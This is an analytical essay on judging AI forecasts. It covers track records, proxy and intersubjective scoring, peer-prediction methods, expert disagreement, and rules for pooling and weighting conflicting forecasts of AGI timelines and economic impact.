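### The choice of questions

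Anyone can improve a track record by choosing easier questions. The annual State of AI Report grades its own predictions, and of the 59 it made from 2018 to 2024, it counts 31 hits, 8 partial hits and 20 misses. The 53% hit rate shouldn't be compared to a coin toss, because most of the predictions were about unusual events, such as the collapse of a particular acquisition. The report points out that predicting nothing unusual "would score well and say nothing". Without a stated probability for each prediction, nobody can tell whether a 53% hit rate is impressive or a sign of overconfidence.

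Very large samples don't remove this problem. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas. A platform that is reliable overall can therefore be a bad standard for the subject a researcher is studying.

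For AI, the settled questions are mostly about benchmarks, because a benchmark produces a clear number within a year or two. Questions about whether AI makes work more pleasant or governments more stable are rarely settled. Nardo doubts that skill at technical forecasting carries over to politics. AI 2027's technical forecasts are roughly on track, Nardo notes, but it also predicted that China would have centralized its AI laboratories by mid-2026, and several still compete independently.

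### From one year to twenty

Many arguments about public opinion concern the 2040s, and nobody has a record of forecasting AI that far ahead. Sempere (2023) argues in *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* that even excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. The nearest substitute for such a record would be evidence that people who forecast accurately over short periods share a particular view of the long run.

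The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such a link in the XPT and did not find one. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. But the test could easily have missed a real connection, because luck affects any score based on so few questions. If r is the true correlation between skill and risk estimates, and k is the share of the variation in scores that reflects skill, the expected correlation is

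r × √k

If r is 0.3 and k is a quarter, the expected correlation is 0.15. With 169 people the standard error is about 0.08, so the study would have had only about an even chance of finding a significant result. Its skill scores also combined questions about AI with questions about climate and weapons. The XPT gives no reason to prefer the long-run views of its most accurate forecasters, but it doesn't show that short-run accuracy is irrelevant.

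The survey about 2025 produced a narrower version of the same result. Epoch AI compared people who expected machines to surpass human workers by 2030 with people who expected this later. The second group predicted benchmark scores slightly more accurately, but the difference was well within chance. People can agree on next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI if they disagree about how much benchmarks matter. The AI Futures Project remarks that accurate benchmark forecasts would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. The qualifier is needed because forecasters with later dates were about as accurate.

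More of the XPT's questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he does, the result will favor the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence. Several more years without AGI would therefore do little to show which group to trust about 2050.

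### Which guides have earned trust

Recent trends and the median forecast of people who follow AI closely have the best records for predicting benchmark scores about a year ahead. Superforecasters' success on other subjects is not a good reason to prefer them here. When the superforecasters' median is well below the trend, the trend deserves more weight. The LEAP question about eight-hour software tasks is similar enough to these benchmark questions that the public's answer of 2037 is probably much too late, though the question hasn't resolved yet.

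For national statistics such as GDP and employment, forecasts of little change from the recent trend have a good record over short periods. Forecasters who expect AI to change these figures sharply within a year or two should have to explain why the trend would break. The same standard doesn't work for AI companies' revenue, which most forecasters have underestimated, or for benchmarks, where forecasts of no change do very badly.

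No source has a record that justifies much trust in its forecasts of AGI dates or of growth in the 2040s. The public's poor overall score in the XPT is some reason to give its long-run forecasts less weight than those of experts or superforecasters. But that score comes from 38 questions that covered at most three years. Experts have no record on forecasts as distant as 2050, so a researcher who marks the public wrong about that year is relying on the experts' reasons.

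## Scoring beliefs that have no clear outcome

Some questions won't be settled for decades, and people may never agree on the answers to others. To score beliefs about these questions, researchers have to use a proxy, which may not rank people correctly.

### When a proxy can replace an outcome

Suppose an event has a true chance p, meaning the probability that someone with all the available evidence would give it. A person who states q gets a penalty of (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it doesn't, so her expected Brier score is

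p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term measures how unpredictable the event is and is the same for everyone. People's expected scores differ only in (q − p)², so whoever is closest to p can expect the best score. A researcher who scores them against a proxy m uses (q − m)² instead, which can change the ranking if m is far from p. In this example, the true chance is 60% and the proxy is 20%.

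| Stated probability | Penalty against the proxy | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0025 | 0.3625 |
| 50% | 0.09 | 0.25 |

The first person looks much better against the proxy, but the second can expect a better score once the outcome is known.

A proxy ranks two people correctly if it falls on the same side of the midpoint between their answers as the true chance, so it doesn't have to be exact. The midpoint between 25% and 50% is 37.5%, so any proxy above that would have ranked those two people correctly. Large differences between people are therefore easier to judge than small ones. The median LEAP expert gives an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If one member of the public says 10% and another says 60%, the experts' figure ranks the second higher, which is correct unless the true chance is below 35%. If they say 70% and 94%, it ranks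 the first higher, but a true chance of 83% would reverse the ranking.

Random errors in a proxy do less harm than consistent ones. *Proper Proxy Scoring Rules* (Witkowski, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) proves that under squared error, an honest answer gets the best expected score if the proxy equals the true chance on average, even if it is never exactly right. The outcome itself is such a proxy, since an event with a true chance of 60% counts as either 1 or 0 but averages 0.6. But if a proxy is 20 percentage points too low on average, so is the answer with the best expected score.

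Witkowski and colleagues tested proxy scoring on 98 questions from a geopolitical forecasting tournament. They tried to identify the better forecaster in each of 210 pairs, using either the real outcomes or a proxy based on the crowd's average forecast. With 30 questions, they estimate that this worked 82% of the time using the outcomes and 73% using the proxy. Guessing would be right half the time, so the proxy's advantage over guessing was a little over a quarter smaller. With four questions or fewer, the proxy did slightly better than the outcomes, probably because luck has a large effect on scores based on so few outcomes.

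That result supports the proxy, but it may not carry over to AI, where forecasters' median predictions for benchmarks have repeatedly been too low. Scoring people against those medians would have rewarded predictions that were too low, and adding more questions of the same kind would only have made the wrong ranking look more certain.

A crowd's average can also be biased when everyone in it is honest and sensible. Suppose a coin comes up heads either 80% or 20% of the time, with both equally likely, and two people each flip it once in private. If both see heads, each should give the next flip a 68% chance of heads. Someone who knew about both flips would say 76%. Witkowski and colleagues therefore push the average forecast ȳ away from 50%:

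m = ȳ² / (ȳ² + (1 − ȳ)²)

This adjustment turns 70% into 84% and 80% into 94%. It makes sense if forecasters reached their answers from separate evidence, but it produces overconfidence if they all relied on the same evidence. It is hard to know how much evidence a panel of AI experts shares.

### Letting people settle the question

Another option is intersubjective resolution, in which people later decide what happened. LEAP would settle its AGI question by the judgment of a majority of its panelists, and the Forecasting Research Institute's XPT would settle a similar one by Nick Bostrom's judgment alone.

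Such questions can get a definite answer, so forecasts about them can have Brier scores. But those scores measure how well people predict a panel or a philosopher. If p is the chance that AGI exists by the deadline, s is the chance that the panel recognizes it if it does, and f is the chance that the panel wrongly says it exists if it doesn't, then

chance of a "yes" = p × s + (1 − p) × f

This equals p if the panel is always right, or if its two kinds of error happen to cancel out.

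Panelists may also disagree about the definition of AGI. The main text of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the eighth wave sets the threshold at a 90th-percentile professional, but a footnote describes AGI as outperforming the best humans on the vast majority of non-physical tasks. A system could easily meet the first definition but not the second, so two panelists who agreed about what it could do might vote differently.

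### The dispute over LEAP's wording

LEAP's question about its slow, moderate and rapid scenarios asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one as the best match at the end of 2030. When the report came out in November 2025, it stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress. The report had confused three questions:

1. What is the chance that progress will be rapid?
2. What is the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice?
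3. What percentage of the panel will choose "rapid"?

The institute asked the third question, but described it in a footnote as the second and reported the results in the main text as answers to the first.

The correct answers can be far apart. Suppose someone sees a 23% chance of rapid progress. She thinks that the panel will choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress really is rapid and with 20% probability if it isn't. Her answer to the second question should be

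0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 0.36

or 36%. If she thought the panel had only a 10% chance of choosing "rapid" by mistake, she should say 28%.

Her best answer to the third question depends on the scoring rule. Suppose she expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. LEAP squares the error on this question, so her best answer is the average of the two results, weighted by their probabilities, which is again 36%. If LEAP had used the absolute error, her best answer would have been 20%, the more likely of the two results. Few people would work this out partway through a long survey, after reading several pages of scenarios. One participating superforecaster, David Mathers, later said he had misread the question.

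Nobody can therefore work out from the 23% what the experts believed. If they all misread the third question as the first, their average belief was 23%. If they all understood it and shared the assumptions in the example, it was about 4%, because (0.23 − 0.20) / 0.70 ≈ 0.04. The true average is probably somewhere between the two, which is a very wide range for a result the institute had featured prominently.

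Bouchard raised the problem in November 2025 by comparing the question to one about a volcano in Iceland. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 51% chance of an eruption by 2050, and a survey asks what percentage of volcanologists will say in 2050 that the volcano has erupted. Bouchard thought the expert should answer 100%, since nearly all volcanologists would agree on what had happened. But under squared error the best answer is 51%, the same as the probability of an eruption. The two numbers match only because volcanologists can tell whether a volcano has erupted. Respondents would also have to understand the scoring rule, and Bouchard reasonably doubted that all of them would.

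By December 2 the institute had corrected the report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". Bouchard gives much of the credit to the blogger titotal, who took up the argument with the institute. The institute's researchers still defended the design. Connacher Murphy argued that intersubjective resolution lets the institute reward people for accuracy on a question that otherwise has no agreed answer.

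Ezra Karger, also at the institute, gave the example of Bob, a stubborn panelist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Karger argued that asking Bob to predict what his colleagues will say is still useful because it separates his own view from the panel's. He also thought critics were exaggerating the error's importance, since the report had five main findings, each supported by several pieces of evidence.

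titotal accepted that the rest of the report still stood, but didn't think a single number could separate the two views. Someone who answers 50% may think that rapid progress has an even chance and that the panel will recognize it. Or she may think that the panelists will choose at random, whatever AI can do by then. titotal suggested asking people for their own probability as well as a prediction of the panel's choice. That seems the better design, because the institute could score the prediction and report the probability.

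### Rewarding honest answers without outcomes

A survey respondent has little reason to think hard about the year 2100 if nobody will check the answer. Economists and computer scientists have devised ways to reward careful answers by comparing them with other people's. Proxy scoring is one of these methods when the proxy comes from the crowd's own forecasts. It assumes the crowd is right on average, so if the crowd is biased, the method rewards people for sharing the bias.

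*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) proposes dividing skilled forecasters into two teams and paying each person according to how close their forecast is to the other team's median. If you expect the other team to look carefully for the truth, you can earn the most by doing the same.

But people could also earn the prize by agreeing on a lazy answer. Suppose three forecasters have to say how many people pandemics will kill over the next century, and win money only if their answers match. They could all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modeling. In each case, nobody could gain by changing only their own answer. Karger and colleagues rule out the lazy answers by assuming that at least one forecaster always works hard, that the others know this, and that careful work leads everyone to the same answer.

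Reciprocal scoring can also pull a forecaster away from her own view. In the paper's model, she cares about both the truth and the prize. Her best answer is

(α × her own estimate + π × what she expects others to say) / (α + π)

where α is the weight she puts on the truth and π the weight she puts on the prize. If she believes 40%, expects the others to say 20% and cares three times as much about the prize, she should report 25%. Karger and colleagues argue that she has no reason to expect bias from forecasters with strong records. With AI she does have a reason, because superforecasters have underestimated its progress several times.

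Karger and colleagues tested the method on 1,284 people and ten short-term questions, such as the price of oil at the end of June 2021. One group could win money for predicting the outcomes, another for predicting superforecasters' answers, and a third got no reward for accuracy. On the main measure, the first two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of answers, the group predicting superforecasters' answers did slightly worse than the group predicting outcomes.

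Lehmann (2024), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, notes that this was not quite a test of reciprocal scoring, because the superforecasters were trying to predict the outcomes, not the other participants' answers. Their answers therefore gave everyone else a good target. For beliefs about AI in 2050, no one can trust any group's answers to be that close to the truth.

In a second study, two teams of forecasters with strong records predicted in August 2020 how 13 policies would affect deaths from COVID-19 in the United States. The teams never communicated, yet they ranked the policies in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.83. But their combined median forecast for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was 280,000, and the actual number was almost 379,000, which was close to their 75th percentile, so they hadn't ruled it out. In a survey afterwards, seven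 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their true belief, though the average difference was only about 15%.

*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the institute's summary of the XPT, reports that participants who were best at predicting others' views gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction. This could mean that better forecasters worry less, or that people with typical views find it easier to guess what others think.

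The Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, asks people what they believe and how they expect others to answer. It rewards accurate predictions of the other answers, and gives each belief an additional score of

ln(actual share / predicted share)

Suppose 40% of respondents say that AI will do most office work by 2040, but the typical prediction was 25%. "Yes" scores ln(0.40 / 0.25) = 0.47 and "no" scores ln(0.60 / 0.75) = −0.22. In theory, people treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who believes "yes" should therefore expect "yes" to be more common than people in general predict, so she should expect to score best by answering "yes".

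The method assumes that the group is large, that everyone else answers honestly, and that people had the same expectations before they learned anything of their own. If these assumptions hold, it produces honest opinions, but not necessarily correct ones. In the example, "yes" gets the higher score whether or not AI ends up doing most office work.

Some evidence suggests that people answer more honestly when promised a reward for it. Lehmann describes an experiment in which people said they would donate 77% of their earnings to charity, while people who had to donate gave 44%. When researchers promised to reward truthful answers using the truth serum, people said they would give 47%. But most such studies only assure people that honesty will be rewarded, without explaining how the scoring works, so they mainly test the effect of the assurance.

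The scores can be strange. In one study of long-term energy prices, an expert who forecast a rise of either 11% to 25% or 51% or more would have received a high score, but one who forecast a rise in between, of 26% to 50%, would have received a negative score. In an experiment with a related method, players quickly learned to coordinate on false answers that paid more. A control group paid a flat fee was more honest.

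After reviewing more than 25 methods, Lehmann calls the evidence for them "sparse and weak" and does not yet recommend using them in science, policy or business. Lehmann prefers to score people against outcomes when these are available. Simulations in *Proof of principle for a self-governing prediction and forecasting reward algorithm* (2023) point to the same weakness that the proxy formula has. Groups of simulated experts who judged one another's predictions reached the right conclusions only if their average bias stayed below a threshold. The threshold could be quite high, but outsiders who rely on a real group of experts cannot independently check whether the group's bias is below it.

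### Whether these beliefs have a target

One response is that unresolved questions have no calibration target. Until they resolve, there is no frequency of outcomes to compare the stated probabilities with, and every method above compares them with other people's opinions instead.

How convincing this is depends on why the outcome is missing. Under a fixed definition of AGI, we will eventually know whether it arrived by 2050, but too late to grade a survey today. Nobody can ever observe the effect of a law that Congress never passes, although most people would accept that the law would have had some effect. If AI causes human extinction, nobody will be left to compare forecasts with the outcome. Whether AI has been good for the United States depends partly on what people value. Lehmann points out that most scoring methods assume each respondent has seen some evidence of a shared truth, and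 questions whether such a truth exists in some areas of philosophy.

A belief about AGI by 2050 does have a target, contrary to the argument, but nobody can observe it yet. The argument is right that no one can currently show the public to be overconfident or underconfident about that date, and questions that are mainly about values may have no target at all.

Others hold that researchers can still judge an unresolved belief by whether it is coherent, how it responds to evidence and what it implies about questions that resolve sooner. Coherence is the easiest to check. Suppose someone gives AGI a 30% chance by 2040 and a 20% chance by 2050. These answers are incoherent, because AGI that arrives by 2040 has also arrived by 2050. Changing both to 25% would lower their total penalty for inaccuracy whatever happens.

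| Answers for 2040 and 2050 | AGI by 2040 | AGI from 2041 to 2050 | No AGI by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 20% | 1.130 | 0.730 | 0.130 |
| 25% and 25% | 1.125 | 0.625 | 0.125 |

A researcher can show that a respondent has made a mistake without knowing when AGI will arrive. But the test can't identify which answer is wrong, and it is easy to pass. A respondent who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by both dates is coherent, as is one who gives it 99%.

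Response to evidence is harder to score fairly. By Bayes' rule, people should multiply their odds by how much more likely the evidence is if their hypothesis is true than if it is false. Suppose a new result is three times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2040 as it is otherwise. Someone who gave AGI by 2040 a 20% chance has odds of 1 to 4, which should become 3 to 4, or 43%. Someone who gave it 2% should rise only to about 6%. Both responses are correct, though the first is a rise of 23 points and the second a rise of four. The public's forecast of AI's impact rose less than the experts' between 2025 and 2026, but the public started from a lower estimate and had probably seen less of the new evidence, so the smaller rise alone doesn't show that the public ignored the evidence.

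The third test uses questions that resolve sooner. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) propose rewarding forecasters for finding questions that bear on a larger one and for predicting each other's judgments. They accept that the gains may extend only one to five years ahead.

For example, suppose someone gives AGI a 40% chance by 2040. She would raise this to 50% if METR reports an 80% time horizon of eight hours by the end of 2027, and lower it to 20% if it doesn't. If x is the chance she gives to the METR result, her answers fit together only if

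0.5x + 0.2(1 − x) = 0.4

so x must be two-thirds. She has in effect made a forecast for 2027, which METR's results can score long before 2040. If she says that the METR result has only a 30% chance, at least one of her answers has to change.

However, she would learn only a little about 2040 from the result for 2027. By her own probabilities, her expected Brier score on AGI is 0.24 now and would be 0.22 once she knew the METR result, so more than 90% of her uncertainty would remain. She could also explain away a surprise by deciding that time horizons matter less than she had thought. To prevent that, survey researchers would have to ask her for the 50% and the 20% before the result came in.

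## How a non-expert can combine conflicting guides

Few people can check METR's statistics or an economist's growth model, so when such guides conflict, most people have to decide whom to trust or how to combine their answers. The philosopher John Hardwig argued that a layperson's trust in an expert is necessarily blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, is more hopeful and lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts: their arguments, how many other experts agree with them, third parties' assessments of them (including their credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

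### Goldman's evidence applied to AI

When the experts come from different fields, as they do with AI, interests and track records are the most useful of these.

Non-experts can look for conflicts of interest without technical knowledge. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs, which found that 38% of reports funded by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole gap, since companies may also have funded research on drugs they expected to do well. Forecasts by the leaders of AI companies also call for caution about conflicts of interest. Outsiders have more trouble noticing a bias that a whole field shares. Goldman suggests that a field competing with its neighbors for money and recognition may apply lax standards to its own results. Computer scientists could overrate the evidence from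 benchmarks, and economists could overrate the evidence from growth models, even if no individual had a personal stake.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. A novice can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. After enough such predictions come true, people who know no astronomy can recognize astronomers' expertise. People can check forecasts of AI benchmarks and revenue this way within a year or two, but not forecasts of when AGI will arrive. Comparing experts from two fields also requires forecasts of the same thing from both. An economist's good record on GDP and a programmer's good record on benchmarks don't show which of them to trust about jobs in 2040.

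A layperson gets less help from the experts' arguments. She can't judge whether METR's hired programmers were unusually slow, but she can see whether each side answers the other's objections. Goldman counts it as a sign of expertise if one side keeps rebutting the other and the other doesn't respond in kind, though quick, smooth answers may only show skill in debating. This test works poorly between fields. An economist who forecasts 2.5% growth and an engineer who forecasts that AI will complete week-long coding tasks may never rebut each other, because neither has denied what the other said.

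Credentials show what a person is an expert in, but they are a weak guide to accuracy. *Expert Elicitation* (Colson and Cooke, 2018) describes a review of six expert panels in which experts' ratings of one another were related to experience and publications but not to performance. Credentials also can't rank an economist against a computer scientist, because neither field certifies the other's experts.

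Agreement among experts is stronger evidence when they reached their views independently. Suppose a layperson gives a claim even odds, and an expert is three times as likely to endorse it if it is true as if it is false. One endorsement should raise the layperson's probability to 75%. Endorsement by a second, equally reliable expert who judged the matter independently should raise it to 90%, but endorsement by one who merely repeats the first should leave it at 75%. Goldman shows that even if the second expert follows the first only 80% of the time, the second's agreement adds nothing if it would be just as likely when the first was wrong. Economists and computer scientists have different training, so their agreement is probably better evidence than agreement within either field, as long as they are agreeing about the same claim.

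### Splitting the difference

Philosophers have written a lot about what two equally well-informed people should do when they disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two friends, equally good at arithmetic, who divide a restaurant bill in their heads. One calculates $43 each and the other $45. On the "equal weight" view, each should now be about as confident in the other's answer as in her own. On "steadfast" views, each may keep her answer, for example because she trusts her own reasoning or has evidence she can't fully share.

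A third friend who hasn't done the sum has no answer to defend, so those reasons for standing firm don't apply to her. If she knows nothing else about the other two, she should treat $43 and $45 as equally likely. Most people are in her position when experts disagree about AI. Croce, in *The Epistemology of Disagreement*, reports wide agreement that a less well-informed person should move toward a better-informed person's view, though philosophers dispute whether she should defer completely.

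Defenders of equal weight add that a person may not dismiss someone's opinion just because it conflicts with her own. Someone who already thinks AI is overhyped therefore can't distrust METR just because its trend is steep. She needs a separate reason, such as Witkin's evidence about how METR timed its tasks. Under what Croce calls the justificationist view, however, people may hold firm in extreme cases, when they have very strong grounds for their own opinion. For example, a layperson needs no theory of AI to reject a forecast that one company's revenue will exceed world output.

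Splitting the difference means averaging the friends' confidence, not their answers. The third friend should not conclude that everyone owes $44, because neither calculation supports that. Similarly, suppose one expert is 90% sure that AGI will arrive between 2027 and 2033, and another is 90% sure that it will arrive between 2067 and 2073. Averaging their dates produces a confident forecast of 2047 to 2053, which both experts consider very unlikely. Averaging their probabilities instead gives each expert's period about a 45% chance.

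Some statisticians average the dates (more generally, the percentiles) because the combined forecast is narrower. Colson and Cooke find that this substantially reduces performance. According to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026), most applications still average the probabilities.

### Three pooling rules

Combining forecasts usually helps. *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* quotes a 1989 review that called the evidence for this "virtually unanimous". But the result depends on the rule. Suppose three guides put the chance of some AI milestone at 90%, 50% and 20%. The median is 50% and the mean is 53%. Another rule averages the log-odds:

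average log-odds = (1/n) × Σ ln(p / (1 − p))

To combine probabilities of 90%, 50% and 20% this way, a reader first converts them to odds of 9, 1 and 0.25. The product of the odds is 2.25, and its cube root is 1.31. Odds of 1.31 to 1 are a probability of 57%. The next table shows what happens if the highest probability rises and the other two stay the same.

| Most confident guide | Median | Mean | Average in log-odds |
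|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 53% | 57% |
| 99% | 50% | 56% | 74% |
| 99.9% | 50% | 57% | 86% |

When one guide's estimate rises from 90% to 99%, the mean moves as much as it would for any other nine-point rise, and the median doesn't move. In log-odds the change is large, because the stated chance of being wrong has fallen to a tenth of what it was. If log-odds are averaged, a guide who claimed 100% would pull the combined answer to 100% whatever the others thought.

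Averaging the log-odds makes good use of the confident guide's evidence if it is excellent, but the median is safer if she is just overconfident. A layperson who can't tell which is the case should at least try more than one rule. When the rules give 50%, 56% and 74%, reporting only one of these as "the" combined forecast hides the important choice of which rule to use.

### Why averaging can spoil good forecasts

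In 2010, Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting proved that a weighted average of different calibrated forecasts is not calibrated. Suppose an AI milestone needs only two things, new chips and a research breakthrough, which are independent and each have a 50% chance. One forecaster knows only whether the chips will arrive, and the other knows only whether the breakthrough will. Each gives the milestone a 50% chance if the part they know about will arrive and 0% if it won't, so both are calibrated. When both parts will arrive, their forecasts average 50%, but the milestone is certain.

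| Chips | Breakthrough | First forecaster | Second forecaster | Average | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 50% | 50% | 50% | Always happens |
| Yes | No | 50% | 0% | 25% | Never happens |
| No | Yes | 0% | 50% | 25% | Never happens |
| No | No | 0% | 0% | 0% | Never happens |

Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so when either one says 50%, the milestone happens half the time. But when their average is 50%, the milestone always happens, and when it is 25%, the milestone never does. The average isn't extreme enough because each forecaster has only half the relevant information, and averaging doesn't combine the halves. The median and the average in log-odds also give 50% in the top row.

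*Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of the field, describes Ranjan and Gneiting's remedy, which adjusts the average with a curve. The symmetric version raises averages that are above 50% and lowers those below it. It would leave the top row at 50%, so this case needs an asymmetric curve, which statisticians have to fit to past results. They have such results for forecasts of rain or inflation, but nobody has them for AGI.

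### Weighting experts by tested performance

Roger Cooke's method weights experts by their performance on a test instead of weighting them equally. As Colson and Cooke describe it, each expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile for the quantities of interest and for a set of test questions, often about ten, from the same field. The researchers know the answers to the test questions or soon will. With ten test questions, three or more true values would fall outside a calibrated expert's 90% ranges about 7% of the time, and five or more only 0.2% of the time. The accuracy score is a probability of this kind, so it drops quickly as misses increase.

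A separate score rewards narrow ranges, because a range like "between zero and a billion" is rarely wrong but doesn't help. The researchers multiply the two scores to get each expert's weight, and give no weight to experts whose accuracy falls below a cutoff. In a study of invasive species in the Great Lakes, seven of the nine experts got no weight. Equal weights would have produced nearly the same median estimates, but ranges 34% wider on average.

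*Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) reviews 49 studies of expert panels. Only 133 of the 516 experts passed a standard statistical test of accuracy. To check whether the differences between experts were due to luck, the researchers shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times. The real panel's average accuracy beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 studies, whereas luck alone would be expected to produce that result in two or three.

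The researchers also set weights using some of the test questions and checked them on the rest. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies because they gave narrower ranges. But on accuracy alone, equal weights did slightly better, averaging 0.54 against 0.43. Hanea, McBride and colleagues write in *The Value of Performance Weights and Discussion in Aggregated Expert Judgements* that researchers still disagree about the merits of the method, which Cooke invented.

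The method would suit some questions about AI. Researchers could score experts' forecasts of benchmark results and revenue for the coming year, then use those scores to weight their forecasts for the year after. But the test questions have to resemble the forecast being weighted. AI Digest's readers gave well-calibrated ranges for benchmarks and poor ones for revenue, so they would get a different weight for each. For the economy in 2050, nobody knows which test questions would be close enough, and Colson and Cooke warn that predictive expertise may not exist where outcomes depend heavily on human behavior.

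The weights can also depend heavily on which test questions are used. In an ice-sheet study that scored 20 experts on 16 test questions, eight experts got some weight on at least one selection of 13 questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to 100% across selections. A layperson who ranks AI forecasters by a few correct past forecasts is likely to have the same problem.

### Different questions and shared evidence

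Guides can be pooled only if they address the same question. Averaging the Metaculus forecast for human-level machines before 2040 (over 95%) with the LEAP experts' forecast for AGI by 2039 (roughly 20%) gives about 58%, which doesn't estimate the probability of either event. A person who wants to use both has to choose one event and work out what each forecast implies about it.

Shared evidence is harder to spot. LEAP gave its panelists METR's latest measurement when it asked about time horizons, so averaging METR's trend with LEAP's median counts METR's data more than once. Suppose some milestone has a 90% chance according to METR's trend, a forecaster who relies on that trend and a newsletter that repeats it, but a 30% chance according to an economist with separate evidence. The mean of the four estimates is 75%. If the three that depend on METR count as one, the mean is 60%. Laypeople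 can often make this correction, because articles about AI usually mention the chart or survey behind their claims.

### Trends against the economists' survey

Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, argues that people who are cautious about evidence should give trends in benchmarks and revenue more weight than the survey of economists by Karger and colleagues. He thinks such people once had a point when they dismissed human-level AI within a few decades as speculation. Bio Anchors, an influential 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, put the median date at about 2052 by comparing the computing power used to train AI with that of the human brain. The comparison was debatable, and reasonable changes to it moved the date by decades.

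Schubert writes that METR's measurements need fewer assumptions because they record what AI systems can do, and that revenue needs fewer still. Critics can plausibly say that hype inflates share prices, but they would find it harder to argue that people who use AI every day are wrong about its value to them. He concludes that revenue would have to slow dramatically for very long timelines to be right, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who expects this.

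He gives two reasons for discounting the economists, who forecast only 3.5% annual growth by 2050 even if AI progress is rapid. They may not have fully understood how capable AI is in the rapid scenario, and they have probably not thought much about AI and growth. He doesn't consider them experts on this in the way that climate scientists are experts on warming.

One reader, Kevin Kuruc, objected that the survey seemed to have selected economists who work on the effects of AI. He is partly right, since Karger and colleagues recruited people who publish on AI and economics and people who speak at conferences on the subject. But they also recruited faculty from the top 100 economics departments. Participants spent an average of eight hours on the survey, so the claim that they hadn't thought about it looks weak. Schubert's worry about the scenario is more plausible, though the researchers found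 little sign in the written explanations that participants had misread it.

Kuruc also thought 3.5% was a bolder forecast than it sounds, because growth without AI might fall to about 1.75%. That is close to the 1.7% that Karger and colleagues give as a typical long-run forecast from official and private sources. Jacob Peacock made a similar point about employment. Schubert had called a fall in labor force participation from about 61% to 55% slight, but the rate has stayed between 58% and 67% since measurement began in the 1940s, and the pandemic lowered it by only about three points.

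Bouchard replied that revenue could also grow fast in an investment bubble, or if AI is useful but never becomes general, and that people should explain what causes a trend before extending it. Craig Green thought existing systems could drive substantial economic growth even if technical obstacles delayed AGI.

David Mathers pointed out that the survey is compatible with short timelines, because an economist can believe that AI will soon do any work a human can and still expect growth to speed up only modestly. This seems to be the most important reply. It means the benchmark trends and the survey mostly don't conflict, so much of the dispute isn't about how much weight to give each.

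Schubert's ranking is reasonable for AI capability over the next few years, since benchmark trends have a better record there than survey medians. It is less convincing for economic growth, because GDP growth is also a trend, with a far longer history than AI revenue, and a cautious person who extends trends has no obvious reason to extend only one of them. Revenue growth at both Anthropic and OpenAI also turned out to be less steady than it looked in May. At its slower third-quarter rate, Anthropic's revenue would still grow almost fivefold in a year, but it no longer seems that only skeptics who predict a dramatic slowdown have to justify their forecast.

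### Keeping the range

Instead of reducing conflicting guides to one number, people can keep the whole range and treat any view inside it as acceptable. This avoids arbitrary weights, but the range may be too wide to rule anything out. In an example from the magazine Resources, experts predicted a number of positive samples. Their combined 90% range was 1 to 4,769 when they were weighted equally and 60 to 350 when they were weighted by performance.

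One test of a range is how often a random answer would fall inside it. Another is whether it would include the answer of someone who expects nothing to change. The table applies both tests to four questions about AI. The random answers are years from 2027 to 2100, shares from 0% to 100% and growth rates from 0% to 30%. Different limits would change how often random answers fall inside each range.

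| Question | Range | Random answers accepted | Accepts "no change"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| When AI will succeed at 80% of eight-hour software tasks | 2026 to 2030 | 5% | No |
| Share of US work hours with generative AI in 2030 | 9% to 30% | 21% | No |
| US growth around 2050 if AI progress is rapid | 1% to 7% | 20% | Yes |
| When AI will match or surpass humans | 2030 to 2116 | 96% | No |

The range for eight-hour tasks, from METR's trend to LEAP's median expert, is narrow enough to count against the public's answer of 2037. The range for matching humans, from the AI Futures Project's online survey to the AI Impacts question about automating every occupation, rules out almost no date. Much of its width comes from mixing definitions. On LEAP's AGI question alone, the median expert gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, and 36% of the random years fall between those dates.

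The growth figures are the economists' 80% range as Karger and colleagues report it, so they describe outcomes that the economists consider possible rather than the spread of their best guesses. Such a range can show that someone is overconfident, for example if she is certain that growth will stay below 3% in the rapid scenario, but it can't show that a best guess of 2% or 6% is unreasonable. The work-hours range covers the middle half of the experts' best guesses, so it is the right kind of range to compare with a layperson's best guess.

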